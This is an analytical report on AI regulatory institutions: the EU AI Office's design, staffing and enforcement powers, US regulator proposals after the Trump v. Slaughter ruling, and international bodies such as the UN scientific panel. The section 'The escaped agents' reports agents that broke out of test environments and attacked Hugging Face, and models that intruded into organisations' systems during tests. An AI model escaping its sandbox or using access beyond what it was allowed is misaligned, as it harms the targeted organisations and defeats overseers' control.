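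EU law favoured placing the Office inside the Commission rather than creating a separate agency. Since the 1958 *Meroni* case, the EU's Court of Justice has limited how much discretion the institutions can delegate to other bodies. Later judgments relaxed the limit, and one EU agency already fines credit-rating firms, so an AI agency with enforcement powers was possible. But deciding whether to take a model off the market involves wide discretion, and a company would probably have challenged an agency's right to do it.

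Experience with privacy law also favored enforcement by the Commission. National regulators enforce the EU's data protection rules, and because many American technology companies have their European headquarters in Dublin, the Irish regulator received many of the biggest cases. Other countries' regulators complained that it was slow. In 2022 the EU let the Commission police the largest online platforms, and the AI Act uses a similar arrangement for general-purpose models. An office inside the Commission could also start with existing staff, without a contest over which country would host it.

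### The office and its advisers

The office has all four of the jobs that Stix described, and it also promotes AI. The European Commission's *European AI Office* lists six units. One handles regulation and compliance, and another handles AI safety. The other four cover robotics and research excellence, innovation and policy coordination, health and life sciences, and AI "for societal good". This dual mandate means that an official who wants to restrict a model works for the same director as colleagues trying to get European firms to use more AI.

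Lucilla Sioli, a Commission official who had worked on AI policy for years, became the office's first head in June 2024. Euronews (2024) reported that the Commission approved her appointment and the new units faster than she had predicted. The technical posts took much longer to fill. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* that the safety unit had no head for a year and a half, until the Commission chose Matthieu Delescluse, who had two decades of experience in digital policy.

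The lead scientific adviser is supposed to guide the office's testing of general-purpose models and guarantee its "scientific rigor", in the words of a job advertisement quoted by Euronews (2025). Applications closed in December 2024, but the post was still empty a year later. Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor who studies how to verify and control systems that behave partly at random, had taken the post by August 2026, when enforcement began, according to the University of Oxford's *Alessandro Abate appointed Lead Scientific Advisor at The AI Office*. The office therefore had no lead scientific adviser when it oversaw the drafting of its code of practice for AI companies and began a year of technical talks with them.

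It can now also consult a scientific panel of 60 outside experts, whom the Commission appointed on June 1, 2026. They include Yoshua Bengio, Stix and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Members serve renewable two-year terms, and at least 80 percent must come from the EU and a few associated countries, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. They may not work for or have a contract with a company that provides the models, and they must publish their interests, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, last updated in November 2026, also lists Abate as a member, although an employee of the office should not sit on the panel that gives it independent advice.

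The panel can issue a "qualified alert", a formal warning that a model may pose a specific risk across the EU. An alert lets the Commission use its powers to investigate but does not oblige it to.

Each member state has one representative on the AI Board, which advises the Commission and coordinates national regulators but cannot give orders to the AI Office. Jean Carberry chaired the Board in November 2026, when Ireland held the EU's rotating presidency. That month, the Board endorsed rules under which members will elect a chair for two years, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026). This should give the Board more continuity than changing chairs with the presidency every six months.

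### From a question to a fine

The AI Act requires developers of the most advanced general-purpose models to notify the Commission when they know they are building one, assess and reduce "systemic risks" such as help with biological weapons or loss of control, and report serious incidents. It has no licensing system for general-purpose models. Most of these developers use the code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. The Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026.

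Enforcement usually starts with a request for information, which Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the company has to supply, set a deadline and warn of possible fines. If the answers are not enough, the office can evaluate the model itself. The Commission can then order the company to correct a fault or reduce a risk, and in serious cases it can restrict the model's availability in the EU or take it off the market.

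The maximum fine is 3 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15 percent of its turnover. The Commission can also fine a company for ignoring a request, giving misleading answers or obstructing an evaluation.

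The Commission used these powers within a month. In the last week of August, it asked leading developers about the security of their models and how they monitor the models' use, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It asked other companies about copyright and training data. Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported that more than 30 companies received requests in all and that the Commission did not name them.

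### The escaped agents

The office's first big case arose before its new powers took effect. In July 2026 agents running on two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment through an unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during security tests. A testing partner had mistakenly given the models real internet access, and they exploited weak passwords and poorly protected services, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026).

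In October the Commission questioned Anthropic and OpenAI, after taking advice from the scientific panel at a special meeting. It later asked how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected anyone in the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The replies arrived on November 24. On December 4, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson would confirm only that officials were assessing the replies.

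The companies' best defence is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers conclude that the Act does not cover models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official responded that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

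The text of the Act partly supports the Commission. Article 55 requires companies to assess and reduce systemic risks from developing the most advanced models as well as from selling them, so a company that already sells such models in Europe could break the law through careless internal testing. The exemption is also weaker for any model that was already on sale when it escaped. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, describes one of the two OpenAI models as the company's flagship, which suggests it may already have been on sale.

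But under the official's version of the argument, the law would, oddly, begin to protect the public only after the model had escaped. A company that tested a dangerous model just as carelessly would have broken no rule if the model did not escape. Four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who helped negotiate the Act, argue that it does not cover the testing phase and leaves Europeans "unprotected". The Commission rejects this, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* The risk-assessment argument is the better one for the Commission to take to court, since it does not depend on where an escaped agent went. If judges reject it, Parliament and the member states will have to amend the Act to cover companies' internal use of models, which the British institute's directors warned about.

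### Too few people

The office has between 125 and 145 staff, depending on the source, and only a minority work on the most advanced models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* reports that in June 2026 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, put the safety unit at more than 40 people, most of them with technical backgrounds. Other estimates for that summer were 35 or 36. In July, AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) mentioned 38 additional people, but that figure is so close to the size of the safety unit that it may describe the same group. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* suggests that the work will probably need more than 150 people. In late 2024 Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted at least 200 for the safety and compliance units together. These targets are rough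 guesses, but the gap between them and current staffing is large.

Pay is one reason the office has struggled to hire. In 2025 it advertised jobs at $55,000 to $120,000 a year, with low taxes, while technical staff at leading AI companies could earn more than $1 million. According to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, hiring took months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. Staff must be EU citizens, and there is informal pressure to balance nationalities. The British institute can hire people of almost any nationality and pay them more, and at least two of the AI Office's staff moved there in 2025. The office still attracted some strong researchers, including Friederike Grosse-Holz, who came from the British institute.

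A small staff can send out questions but needs much longer to check the answers. In November the Future Society and other groups pointed out that the Act's strictest duties rely on what companies report about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Until it can, the office will depend on companies' declarations much as the IAEA depended on governments' declarations before 1991.

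### Who decides whether to enforce

Officials in the AI Office investigate companies, but the Commission has the final say on fines, and its members are also responsible for trade, industry and relations with Washington. Virkkunen has to both enforce the Act and help European AI companies grow. The head of the AI Office has the job security of an EU official but no fixed term in the post, and the Commission can move its senior managers to other jobs.

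Critics fear that commissioners will spare American companies to avoid a trade fight. After the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google in July 2026 under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). In September the New York Times reported that commissioners had not yet decided whether to regulate AI more strongly, given the economic and geopolitical risks (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*). Benifei wants the Commission to guarantee the office "operational independence".

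The Commission's defenders can reply that nobody else could do the job, because it already has the legal power to act across the EU and can threaten to close a market of some 450 million people. A small agency could order OpenAI to withdraw a model, but it would have no way to respond if the White House imposed tariffs in return. The Google fine also shows that commissioners will sometimes punish an American company despite such threats. But the EU's influence is limited. After American export controls on Anthropic's Mythos model, the EU waited months to test it, and one EU official admits that this could happen again.

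The reply is a convincing argument for letting politicians impose the penalties, but not for letting them control the evidence as well. The EU could leave fines to the Commission but require the office to publish its findings on a model, with secrets removed. Commissioners could still put trade first, but they would have to give public reasons if they decided not to act on the findings or on an alert from the panel. Congress required similar disclosure in 1957, when it made the reactor safety committee's reports public.

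### Ireland's AI Office

Ireland set up a separate body, the AI Office of Ireland, for its part of the work. Its parliament passed the government's bill in about a month without amendment, and the office opened at the end of July 2026. It is an independent statutory authority with a seven-member board. Its chair, Mary Doyle, is a former senior civil servant, according to The Irish Times' *Government appoints chairwoman and board of new AI body* (2026). The first chief executive, Paul Byrne, came from the Medical Council of Ireland, which regulates doctors, as Mondaq's *Irish Artificial Intelligence Act 2026 Signed Into Law* (2026) reports.

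A board gives the Irish office some distance from ministers, although the government appointed its members. The office also has to promote innovation, so it has a mild dual mandate of its own. Its main job is to coordinate, while existing regulators do most of the enforcement, such as the Central Bank for financial services and the Data Protection Commission for personal data. Their officers can inspect premises without warning, take products apart and order a company to stop using a dangerous system, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's New AI Enforcement Framework*. These regulators know their industries, but a company whose product falls under several may have to deal with each one.

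None of them enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models, even for a developer with its European headquarters in Dublin. If an escaped agent attacked an Irish hospital, Doyle's office could bring the Irish authorities together, but the Commission would decide whether to use the AI Act against the company that built the model.

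## Proposals for a US AI regulator

No federal agency in the United States has a general power to inspect a frontier AI model or block its release. The Commerce Department's testing centre tests models by agreement with developers, and the Super Intelligence Force only advises. In 2026 several people proposed stronger or more independent bodies. Their designs range from a private research institute to a cabinet department that would oversee the destruction of forbidden AI systems.

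On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. The ruling made a US AI regulator harder to design, because its designers now have to assume that the president can replace its leaders at any time.

### A commission, an agency or a department

In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Cass Sunstein (2026) proposes a five-member body, with one member as chair. Sunstein is a Harvard law professor who, under President Obama, ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations. He thinks five people would deliberate better than one and bring more points of view to the top of the agency.

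The commission could investigate AI companies, require regular reports from them, write binding rules and fine those that broke them. Courts could review its rules and fines, and it would generally have to weigh costs against benefits. It could also issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats. It might have to report on the dangers of AI within 90 days of its creation, perhaps in secret and public versions.

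Sunstein calls these notes tentative and leaves open whether the commission should license AI and whether AI companies should pay for it. Licensing is the bigger question because it makes a company wait for approval. Without it, the commission has to notice a danger and act in time, and regular reports might not give it enough warning because companies use new models internally for months before releasing them.

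A five-member commission that decides by vote is also poorly suited to emergencies, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) showed at Three Mile Island. Sunstein does not say whether the chair could issue an emergency order alone. The AI Kill Switch Act, which the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, would give a similar power to one official. The homeland security secretary would consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, and could then order a developer to slow or shut down a system that can cause catastrophic harm, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu (2026). This would be quicker than a commission vote and need no new agency, but the secretary would still need experts who could recognise a dangerous system.

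Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman from California, wants a new agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. In an interview with the Bucks County Beacon, he named the NRC, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as examples, and asked for something stronger than the Commerce Department's centre. The first two are five-member commissions, but the FAA has a single administrator and is part of the Transportation Department. Khanna's examples therefore give a fair idea of how strong the agency should be, but leave open whether a commission or a single administrator should run it.

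The FAA also shows the risk of a regulator relying on a company's own experts. Airlines cannot fly a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it, but the FAA let Boeing employees do much of the safety assessment for the 737 MAX. Two of these planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

The most far-reaching proposal is a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on September 3. It would ban artificial superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had set safety rules and a procedure for reviewing models. In proposing it, Sanders cited the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

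*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, describes an agency that would monitor frontier models at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as resisting shutdown. A board of experts would advise the agency. People who broke the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

The proposal defines superintelligence to include any system that matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. Read strictly, this might cover models already on sale. The new secretary would have to decide what the ban meant in practice, much as members of Britain's embryo authority had to interpret a few words about altering a cell. The president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at will, so the White House would have considerable influence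 over that decision.

A president who dislikes regulation can usually weaken an agency by leaving its top posts empty, but under this proposal empty posts would prolong the pause. AI companies would therefore want a secretary and a set of rules as soon as possible. They would also want weak rules, and a sympathetic president could end the pause by having the secretary issue some.

### An inquiry or a research institute first

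Zoë Baird, who advised the commerce secretary on technology under President Biden, thinks Congress is not yet ready to design a regulator. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) proposes a bipartisan commission of inquiry that would make its first report within six months. Its members would include congressional leaders, former officials, AI developers, public interest groups and independent experts.

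Baird wants the inquiry to settle what the federal government should do and which skills it lacks, what developers and users of AI are responsible for, how companies and governments should share information about risks, and which international agreements are most urgent. She asks Congress to require a government safety review and independent reviewers inside AI companies right away, before the inquiry ends.

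Baird's main precedents come from intelligence policy. After the Cold War, some members of Congress wanted to abolish the CIA, but a commission advised redirecting the intelligence agencies to new threats such as terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, a private task force convened by the Markle Foundation, which Baird then ran, took six months to work out how agencies could share intelligence. The 9/11 Commission later adopted its ideas, and Congress made them law.

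The first precedent is less encouraging than Baird suggests. The post-Cold War commission reported in 1996, but five years later the intelligence agencies still failed to share what they knew about the September 11 hijackers, and Congress acted on good advice only after the attacks. Earlier congressional working groups on AI also produced road maps but no major law. Still, six months is a short delay, and the inquiry would do little harm if Congress also took the immediate steps.

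Scott Wallsten of the Technology Policy Institute thinks nobody understands competition in AI well enough to know whether, when or how to govern it, and wants a small private institute to study that first. He would base it on the RAND Corporation, whose researchers spent about fifteen years developing ideas such as deterrence and second-strike capability, which later helped governments negotiate over nuclear weapons. The institute would study the incentives of companies and governments, and whether companies' published safety policies restrain them. It would not need access to AI models.

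AI companies and foundations would pay about $250 million into a trust to fund the institute. The institute would spend $12 million a year, just under 5 percent of the trust, which a well-invested endowment can roughly sustain. Donors would have no board seats and no veto over research. The institute would be outside Washington, to keep it away from politicians. If its work had not influenced any decisions after five years, the founders should redesign or close it.

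Wallsten's safeguards would be weakest in the institute's first two years, when it would ask AI companies for money while studying them and use its early research to attract donors. Foundations could fund those two years instead. Even a fully independent institute could advise a regulator but could not replace one, because it would have no power to demand documents or stop a release.

### What the Supreme Court left standing

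The reasoning in the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) applies well beyond the FTC. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to dismiss anyone who exercises part of it. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Court had avoided this conclusion by describing the FTC's work as partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts rejected those labels and overruled what remained of the case. In his view, an agency uses executive power when it carries out a law against private parties. The FTC does so by writing binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them in court.

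Sunstein's commission would also write binding rules and punish companies, and he accepts that Congress probably cannot make it independent. If Congress protected its members from dismissal anyway, courts would probably strike out that clause and keep the rest of the law, as the Supreme Court has done before. The president would then control every power that Congress had meant to give an independent body. Congress could provide that the strongest powers lapse if courts reject the protection, but the commission might then be too weak to do its job.

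The Federal Reserve is the main exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court refused 5–4 to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her lawsuit continued. Trump had accused Cook of mortgage fraud, which she denies. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that governors can still be removed only for cause and must receive notice and a chance to respond. Courts still have to decide whether the accusation would justify dismissal.

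The majority relied on the long tradition of keeping central banking away from politics, which an AI regulator lacks. According to the Congressional Research Service, the dissenting justices asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. Their question is fair, because political pressure could distort a judgement about a dangerous AI model as easily as one about interest rates.

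The Court did not decide whether Congress can protect judges on special courts such as the Tax Court from dismissal, or how far a president can directly dismiss lower officials whom an agency head appoints. The most useful gap for AI is that the new rule may not cover bodies that only investigate and inform. Roberts cited an older ruling that treated such work as help for Congress, and Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026) notes that agencies in the legislative branch may also fall outside the rule.

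Congress could therefore split Sunstein's commission into two bodies. A board attached to Congress would gather evidence and publish findings, and the president could not dismiss its members. A regulator under the president would write rules and impose fines. The president could then ignore the board's warnings but could not easily suppress them. Congress's audit office, the GAO, already works in a similar way, under a head who serves a 15-year term. The board might not be able to force companies to hand over models for testing, because a court might call that executive power.

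### How fast a president can take over a commission

Suppose a commission has five members with five-year terms, and one term ends every June 30. A new president takes office on January 20, when all five members are appointees of a political opponent. If the president cannot dismiss anyone, the first seat becomes vacant after about 5 months, the second after 17 and the third after 29. Even if the Senate confirms every replacement immediately, the president's appointees are a majority for only the last 19 months of the four-year presidential term.

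A rule that no more than three members may come from one party, as at the FTC, usually shortens the wait. If the president inherits two allies and three opponents, replacing one opponent is enough for a majority. That takes 5 months if an opponent's term ends first, but 29 months if both allies' terms end before any opponent's. If the terms end in random order, the average wait is 11 months.

In practice, members often leave early. The FTC had three Democrats and two Republicans when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He named a new chair on his first day, and the former chair, Lina Khan, resigned a few weeks later, as is customary. The commission was then evenly split until Trump dismissed the two remaining Democrats in March.

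Under the 2026 ruling, a president can dismiss all three opponents on January 20, leaving the two allies as the whole commission without a Senate vote. Existing rules would last longer, because the new majority would normally have to publish a proposal, invite comments and give reasons that a court would accept before repealing one. But it could drop investigations and stop enforcing the rules the same day.

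### What protection is left

Sunstein suggests that the president could publicly promise to dismiss members only for cause. Nobody could enforce the promise, but customs of this kind have worked before. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority in *Slaughter*, noted that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission had generally been independent in practice, although no statute formally protects them. However, courts had assumed that those members were protected, and a new pledge would lack that advantage. It would also commit only the president who made it.

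Congress can still decide how many votes a commission needs to act. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring minimum attendance and supermajority votes. If every decision required four votes and no party could hold more than three seats, a president would need at least one vote from outside their party. Presidents can sometimes find members of the other party who agree with them, but the Senate would have to confirm those members.

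A voting rule like this can also help a president who wants no regulation at all, because leaving seats empty can stop the commission from voting. The effect would depend on whether companies needed a license to release their systems, which Sunstein leaves open. If not, they could release whatever they liked while the commission was unable to vote. Under a licensing requirement, the commission could approve nothing, so the companies would press the president to fill the seats.

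A legal duty to report to Congress on fixed dates would be cheap and useful. In June 2026 White House officials told the Commerce Department's centre to stop publishing its assessments. Under a reporting duty, they would have had to break the law to do this. They could still press the centre to soften a report, so the law should also give congressional committees access to the underlying test results.

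Independent funding offers less protection. Fees from AI companies would spare a commission yearly budget fights, but Trump changed the NRC's instructions in 2025 even though it gets most of its money from fees. Charging for each approval would also give the commission a financial incentive to approve more models. An annual charge based on a company's revenue, at a rate set by Congress, would avoid that problem.

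State regulators are better protected from the president, who neither appoints nor dismisses them. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, covers AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety plans and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). An office in the state's financial regulator, which answers to the governor, will oversee them. A similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time and will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

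These laws require companies to disclose more but do not create a licensing system. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold and would be negligible for larger developers. The public could still learn things from incident reports and audits that a federal agency under political pressure might withhold.

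Congress could override the state laws, and many companies want it to. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI plan for giving far more detail on how federal law would replace state law than on the tests, thresholds and assessors the system would need. Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from California, proposes protecting companies from state liability for a category of risk if they meet the Commerce Department centre's best practices for that category, according to his office.

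Not all Republicans favour overriding the states. Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter" in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Quartz (2026) reports that Anthropic would keep state rules unless Congress passes something at least as strict as the company's own proposal. Anthropic's position is safer because a president could empty a new federal regulator on the first day in office. Congress should not cancel the state laws before the regulator has shown it can work.

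### Would a regulator stall the industry?

Some AI companies are asking for binding rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the government to block or reverse the release of models that fail high safety standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements after some of its agents went rogue, as the journalist Courtney Rozen reported. Regulation could still do harm, because large companies can afford lawyers and audits whose cost would ruin a smaller rival. Hindustan Times reports that some large companies have also privately lobbied against rules they consider too burdensome.

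A revenue threshold like New York's $500 million would exempt most small companies. A bipartisan draft bill in the House uses the same threshold and would require developers above it to publish safety reports before releasing new frontier models. A company that already tests its models could probably publish these reports without much delay.

Licensing is more likely to slow the industry, especially at first. The Institute for Security and Technology's complaint about missing tests and thresholds applies to any regulator that has to approve models. If Congress required licences before reliable tests existed, officials would either hold up models they could not assess or approve them anyway. It would be better to start with investigation, incident reports and emergency orders, then require licences for a few of the most capable models once the tests are good enough.

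The objection is clearly correct about the Sanders–Casar bill, which is meant to pause advanced AI development. Its supporters think the delay is justified. But an American pause would not bind developers in China, and the bill can only direct the government to seek international agreements.

### Would politicians misuse it?

In The Blaze's *Bern notice*, Justin Haskins accepts that advanced AI may be dangerous but fears that officials in a cabinet department would favour companies with political connections or promote their own ideology. He would rather leave more power with the states, so that one captured regulator cannot control the whole industry. He concedes that fifty sets of rules would be hard to follow.

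*Slaughter* strengthens this objection. In his separate opinion, Gorsuch warned that a company might survive an investigation by one agency, but that the president can now direct several agencies against it at once. An AI regulator would add another agency to these. If it could refuse licences, a president could threaten to keep a company's most valuable product off the market.

Politicians can already put pressure on AI companies without a regulator, as the Commerce Department did when it made Anthropic block foreign users in June 2026. A statute could require officials to publish the standard they applied and the test results behind a decision, and let the company appeal. But appeals are slow, and a developer that wins after a year may find that competitors have overtaken its model, so emergency orders should expire after a few weeks unless a judge extends them.

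Roberts answers fears of misuse by arguing that voters know whom to blame when the president is in charge. But voters can assign blame only if they can see what happened, and much of the evidence about dangerous models is secret. Congress would do better to accept that the president will control the regulator and to put the people who check its work outside the agency. The Kemeny Commission proposed a similar split for nuclear power in 1979. An outside oversight committee whose members the president could not dismiss would offer more protection than a five-member commission that the president could dismiss in a day.

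## Proposals for an international AI body

Even a strong American regulator would have no power over a model that a company trains in China and lets anyone download. Many researchers and some governments therefore want an international body as well. The international bodies that exist so far only gather evidence and hold meetings. Some proposals would send inspectors into data centres, and one would have the United States and its allies train the most powerful models themselves.

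### The UN panel

On August 26, 2025, the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, along with a Global Dialogue at which governments discuss the panel's findings. The General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets the panel's size at 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. Each year they summarise existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI, without telling governments what to do.

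UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended the 40 members after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

The resolution founding the AI panel had passed by consensus, but in February 2026 the United States demanded a recorded vote on the panel's members. The General Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. AP (2026) quoted the American delegate as saying that the United States would "not cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that Ukraine abstained because it saw a conflict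 of interest in the Russian member's links to state institutions.

On March 3 the members elected two co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who had won the Nobel Peace Prize. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

Governments disagreed about how independent the panel should be. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI for a bloc of developing countries, says his side wanted governments to have some say in running the panel, but richer countries refused. In the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), governments help set the questions and approve the summaries, and a cycle of reports takes six or seven years. The AI panel needs no such approval and can report every year.

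The resolution does not explain how the panel's members should handle evidence or settle disagreements. The British delegate asked the members to agree on procedures and publish them. Oweke also points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at big American technology companies. The limit on nationality does not exclude these four because none of them is American. The panel's two American members are both academics.

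The panel's finances are weak too, because it must rely on existing UN resources and voluntary contributions, much as the UN Environment Programme did after 1972. In 2027, more than a year before the first members' terms end, the Assembly can decide whether to continue the panel.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first findings, the *Preliminary Report*, on July 1, 2026, less than four months after its members first met. The panel warns that safeguards are not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, and that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the report's main value is in how quickly experts from different countries agreed on several core questions.

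Governments discussed the report at the first Global Dialogue, in Geneva on July 6 and 7. Guterres later said that 111 of the countries there had never taken part in talks on AI governance, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The Dialogue meets for at most two days a year and cannot make rules. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027, must seek "common understandings" among governments on what to do first.

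### A report built around one chair

Bengio was already leading a similar project, the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at the 2023 Bletchley summit. Britain, as host, named him chair. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Ravindran and colleagues, 2026), 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) each nominated an adviser. More than 100 experts contributed under Bengio's lead and had full discretion over the content. Like the UN panel, the experts make no specific policy recommendations.

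A single chair can pick writers quickly and does not need the agreement of colleagues whose governments dislike a finding. But readers then have to trust that person's judgement. Bengio has warned for years about losing control of AI and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer systems, so a sceptical government can dismiss the report as one scientist's opinion. The UN panel is harder to dismiss this way because its members come from every region and elected their own leaders. However, governments have more ways to pressure the panel. They can nominate members, vote against the list or let the mandate lapse.

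The panel's fast start suggests that an elected group need not be slow, though a preliminary report is easier to agree on than a full one. Bengio's double role is a drawback because two reports under different leaders could check each other, and a government that distrusts him now has no other source for a second opinion.

### Guterres's deadline

At a summit in Barbados on November 23, 2026, Guterres asked governments to go beyond gathering evidence and called for a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (Arab News, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). The framework would include common safety measures, coordinated testing, minimum rules on transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models.

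The summit's closing call, quoted in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, was weaker, asking governments only to "begin discussions". The organisers had never aimed for a treaty. Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi* reports that they wanted principles and methods that each country could adapt. Poorer countries would probably gain the most, because they have little capacity of their own. A UN official said that high-income countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six.

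Two days after Guterres's speech, a UN committee voted on a draft resolution affirming the UN's role in bringing countries together to discuss civilian AI. It passed 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after the United States and the European Union objected, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026). Fewer than half of the countries that took part supported even this modest draft, so independent oversight of frontier models within a year looks very unlikely. Guterres's successor will have to decide whether to keep pressing for such oversight.

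### Seven possible jobs

Proposals for a permanent body differ mainly in the job it would do. In 2023 Matthijs Maas and José Jaime Villalobos reviewed them for what is now the Institute for Law and AI and sorted them into seven models. Existing organisations suggest how each might work.

| Job | Existing example | Who would run it | What it would inspect | What a country would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
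| Build scientific consensus | IPCC | Scientists | Published research | Evidence it could not gather alone |
| Build political consensus | UN climate conferences | Governments | Nothing | A say in common principles |
| Coordinate regulation | International Civil Aviation Organization | National regulators | Each member's rules and how well it applies them | Similar rules for its companies abroad |
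| Enforce standards or limits | IAEA | A director and inspectors, under a board of states | Data centres, chips or models | Assurance that rivals comply |
| Respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board | National officials | Reports of incidents | Early warning and help |
| Do joint research | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Member states | Its own laboratory | Equipment and results it could not afford alone |
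| Share benefits | Gavi, the vaccine alliance | Donors and recipients | How recipients use the aid | Cheaper access to the technology |

The UN panel on AI assesses the scientific evidence, and the Global Dialogue gives governments a forum to discuss policy. Governments would have to give up the most for enforcement, because foreign inspectors would need access to commercial and military secrets. One body can do several jobs, as the IAEA does by both enforcing limits on nuclear technology and sharing its benefits.

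### Belfield's four institutions

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, developed one of the more detailed plans. His *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) describes four linked institutions, each of which would reward participation with access to advanced chips.

The plan assumes that the best models will keep needing far more computing power. OpenAI used about 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as it had for GPT-2, and Belfield thought another 10,000-fold increase was possible by 2030. A training run of that size would need a data centre drawing about five gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Very few companies could pay for such a data centre, and it would be hard to hide.

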